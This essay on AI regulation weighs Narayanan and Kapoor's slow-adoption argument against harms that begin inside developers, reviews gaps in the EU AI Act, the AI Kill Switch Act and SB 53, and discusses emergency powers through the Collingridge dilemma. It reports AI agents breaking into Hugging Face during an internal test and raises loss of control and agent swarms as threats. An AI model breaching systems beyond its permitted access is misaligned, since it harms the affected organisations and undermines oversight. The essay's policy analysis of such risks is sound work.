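Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that governments need to keep up with each new model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Adoption takes decades even when methods improve monthly. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the main benefits of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

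Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. A hospital, for example, has to test a system on its own patients, train its staff and satisfy regulators. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in practice. Such failures slow adoption and give regulators experience with small harms before large ones become possible. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, and are sceptical of broad restrictions on who may develop AI.

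If this argument is right, the EU's postponement matters less than it appears to, because employers and schools that adopt AI slowly will do much of their adopting after the new dates. By the same reasoning, a law that takes two years need not come too late, because its timeliness depends on how fast people hand important decisions to AI, which benchmark scores do not measure.

This argument works less well for harm that begins inside a developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. The harm occurred without any hospital or bank adopting the models. Developers also use AI in their own research, and they can introduce a new model there without asking any regulator. The slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come after this internal use.

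They could fairly answer that the breach was a familiar kind of security failure, that nobody died, and that the companies involved repaired the damage. They also reject the idea that a system would quickly turn greater ability into power that people could not take back. Their argument depends mostly on this second claim, which makes it reasonable to wait for evidence from early accidents. Readers who reject it will find little reassurance in how slowly hospitals adopt AI.

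Existing and proposed rules mostly begin too late for internal harm:

- The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Lawyers dispute even that reading.
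- The AI Kill Switch Act would exclude incidents during structured testing and cover only systems offered to others. It might therefore not apply to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast also describes a test of $500 million in earnings from the system in the previous year, which a brand-new model could hardly meet.
- California's SB 53 does reach inside companies. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But the state can't order them to stop.

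### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

AI has already produced examples of both halves of this dilemma. In 2021 the Commission could have written strict rules for general-purpose models with little disruption to anyone, but it did not know that they would matter. By June 2026 the harm was easier to imagine, but switching off one model disrupted a vast number of users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over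 a narrow flaw. Nobody could undo the release of an open-weight model or a permanent loss of control.

Collingridge's own answer was to avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. A legislature could apply this to AI by deciding in advance who may intervene, on what evidence and for how long, without predicting the exact harm. This preparation matters most when there is little warning. Amodei wrote in September that a dangerous swarm of agents might be 6 to 12 months away. A regulator that already had the power to intervene could act in the first week, but a bill introduced the day he wrote would take effect at the end of this period on California's timetable and ten months later on New York's.

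An emergency power to block AI deployments is easy to design badly. OSHA needed so much evidence to use its emergency authority that it left the authority unused for decades. The Commerce Department seems to have faced too few requirements in June, when it could act in secret on a single report. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. Requiring published reasons, an expiry date and quick court review would make abuse harder and slow an emergency order only a little.

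Officials also have to be able to recognise an emergency. GAO found that the American mine safety agency has an advantage in writing rules because its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year and a dedicated research group studies the hazards. OSHA had to arrange time-consuming site visits to get the same kind of information. AISI's continual testing gives Britain some similar knowledge about AI, but the institute can't order a company to stop, and by September 2026 the British government still had no frontier AI bill on its list.
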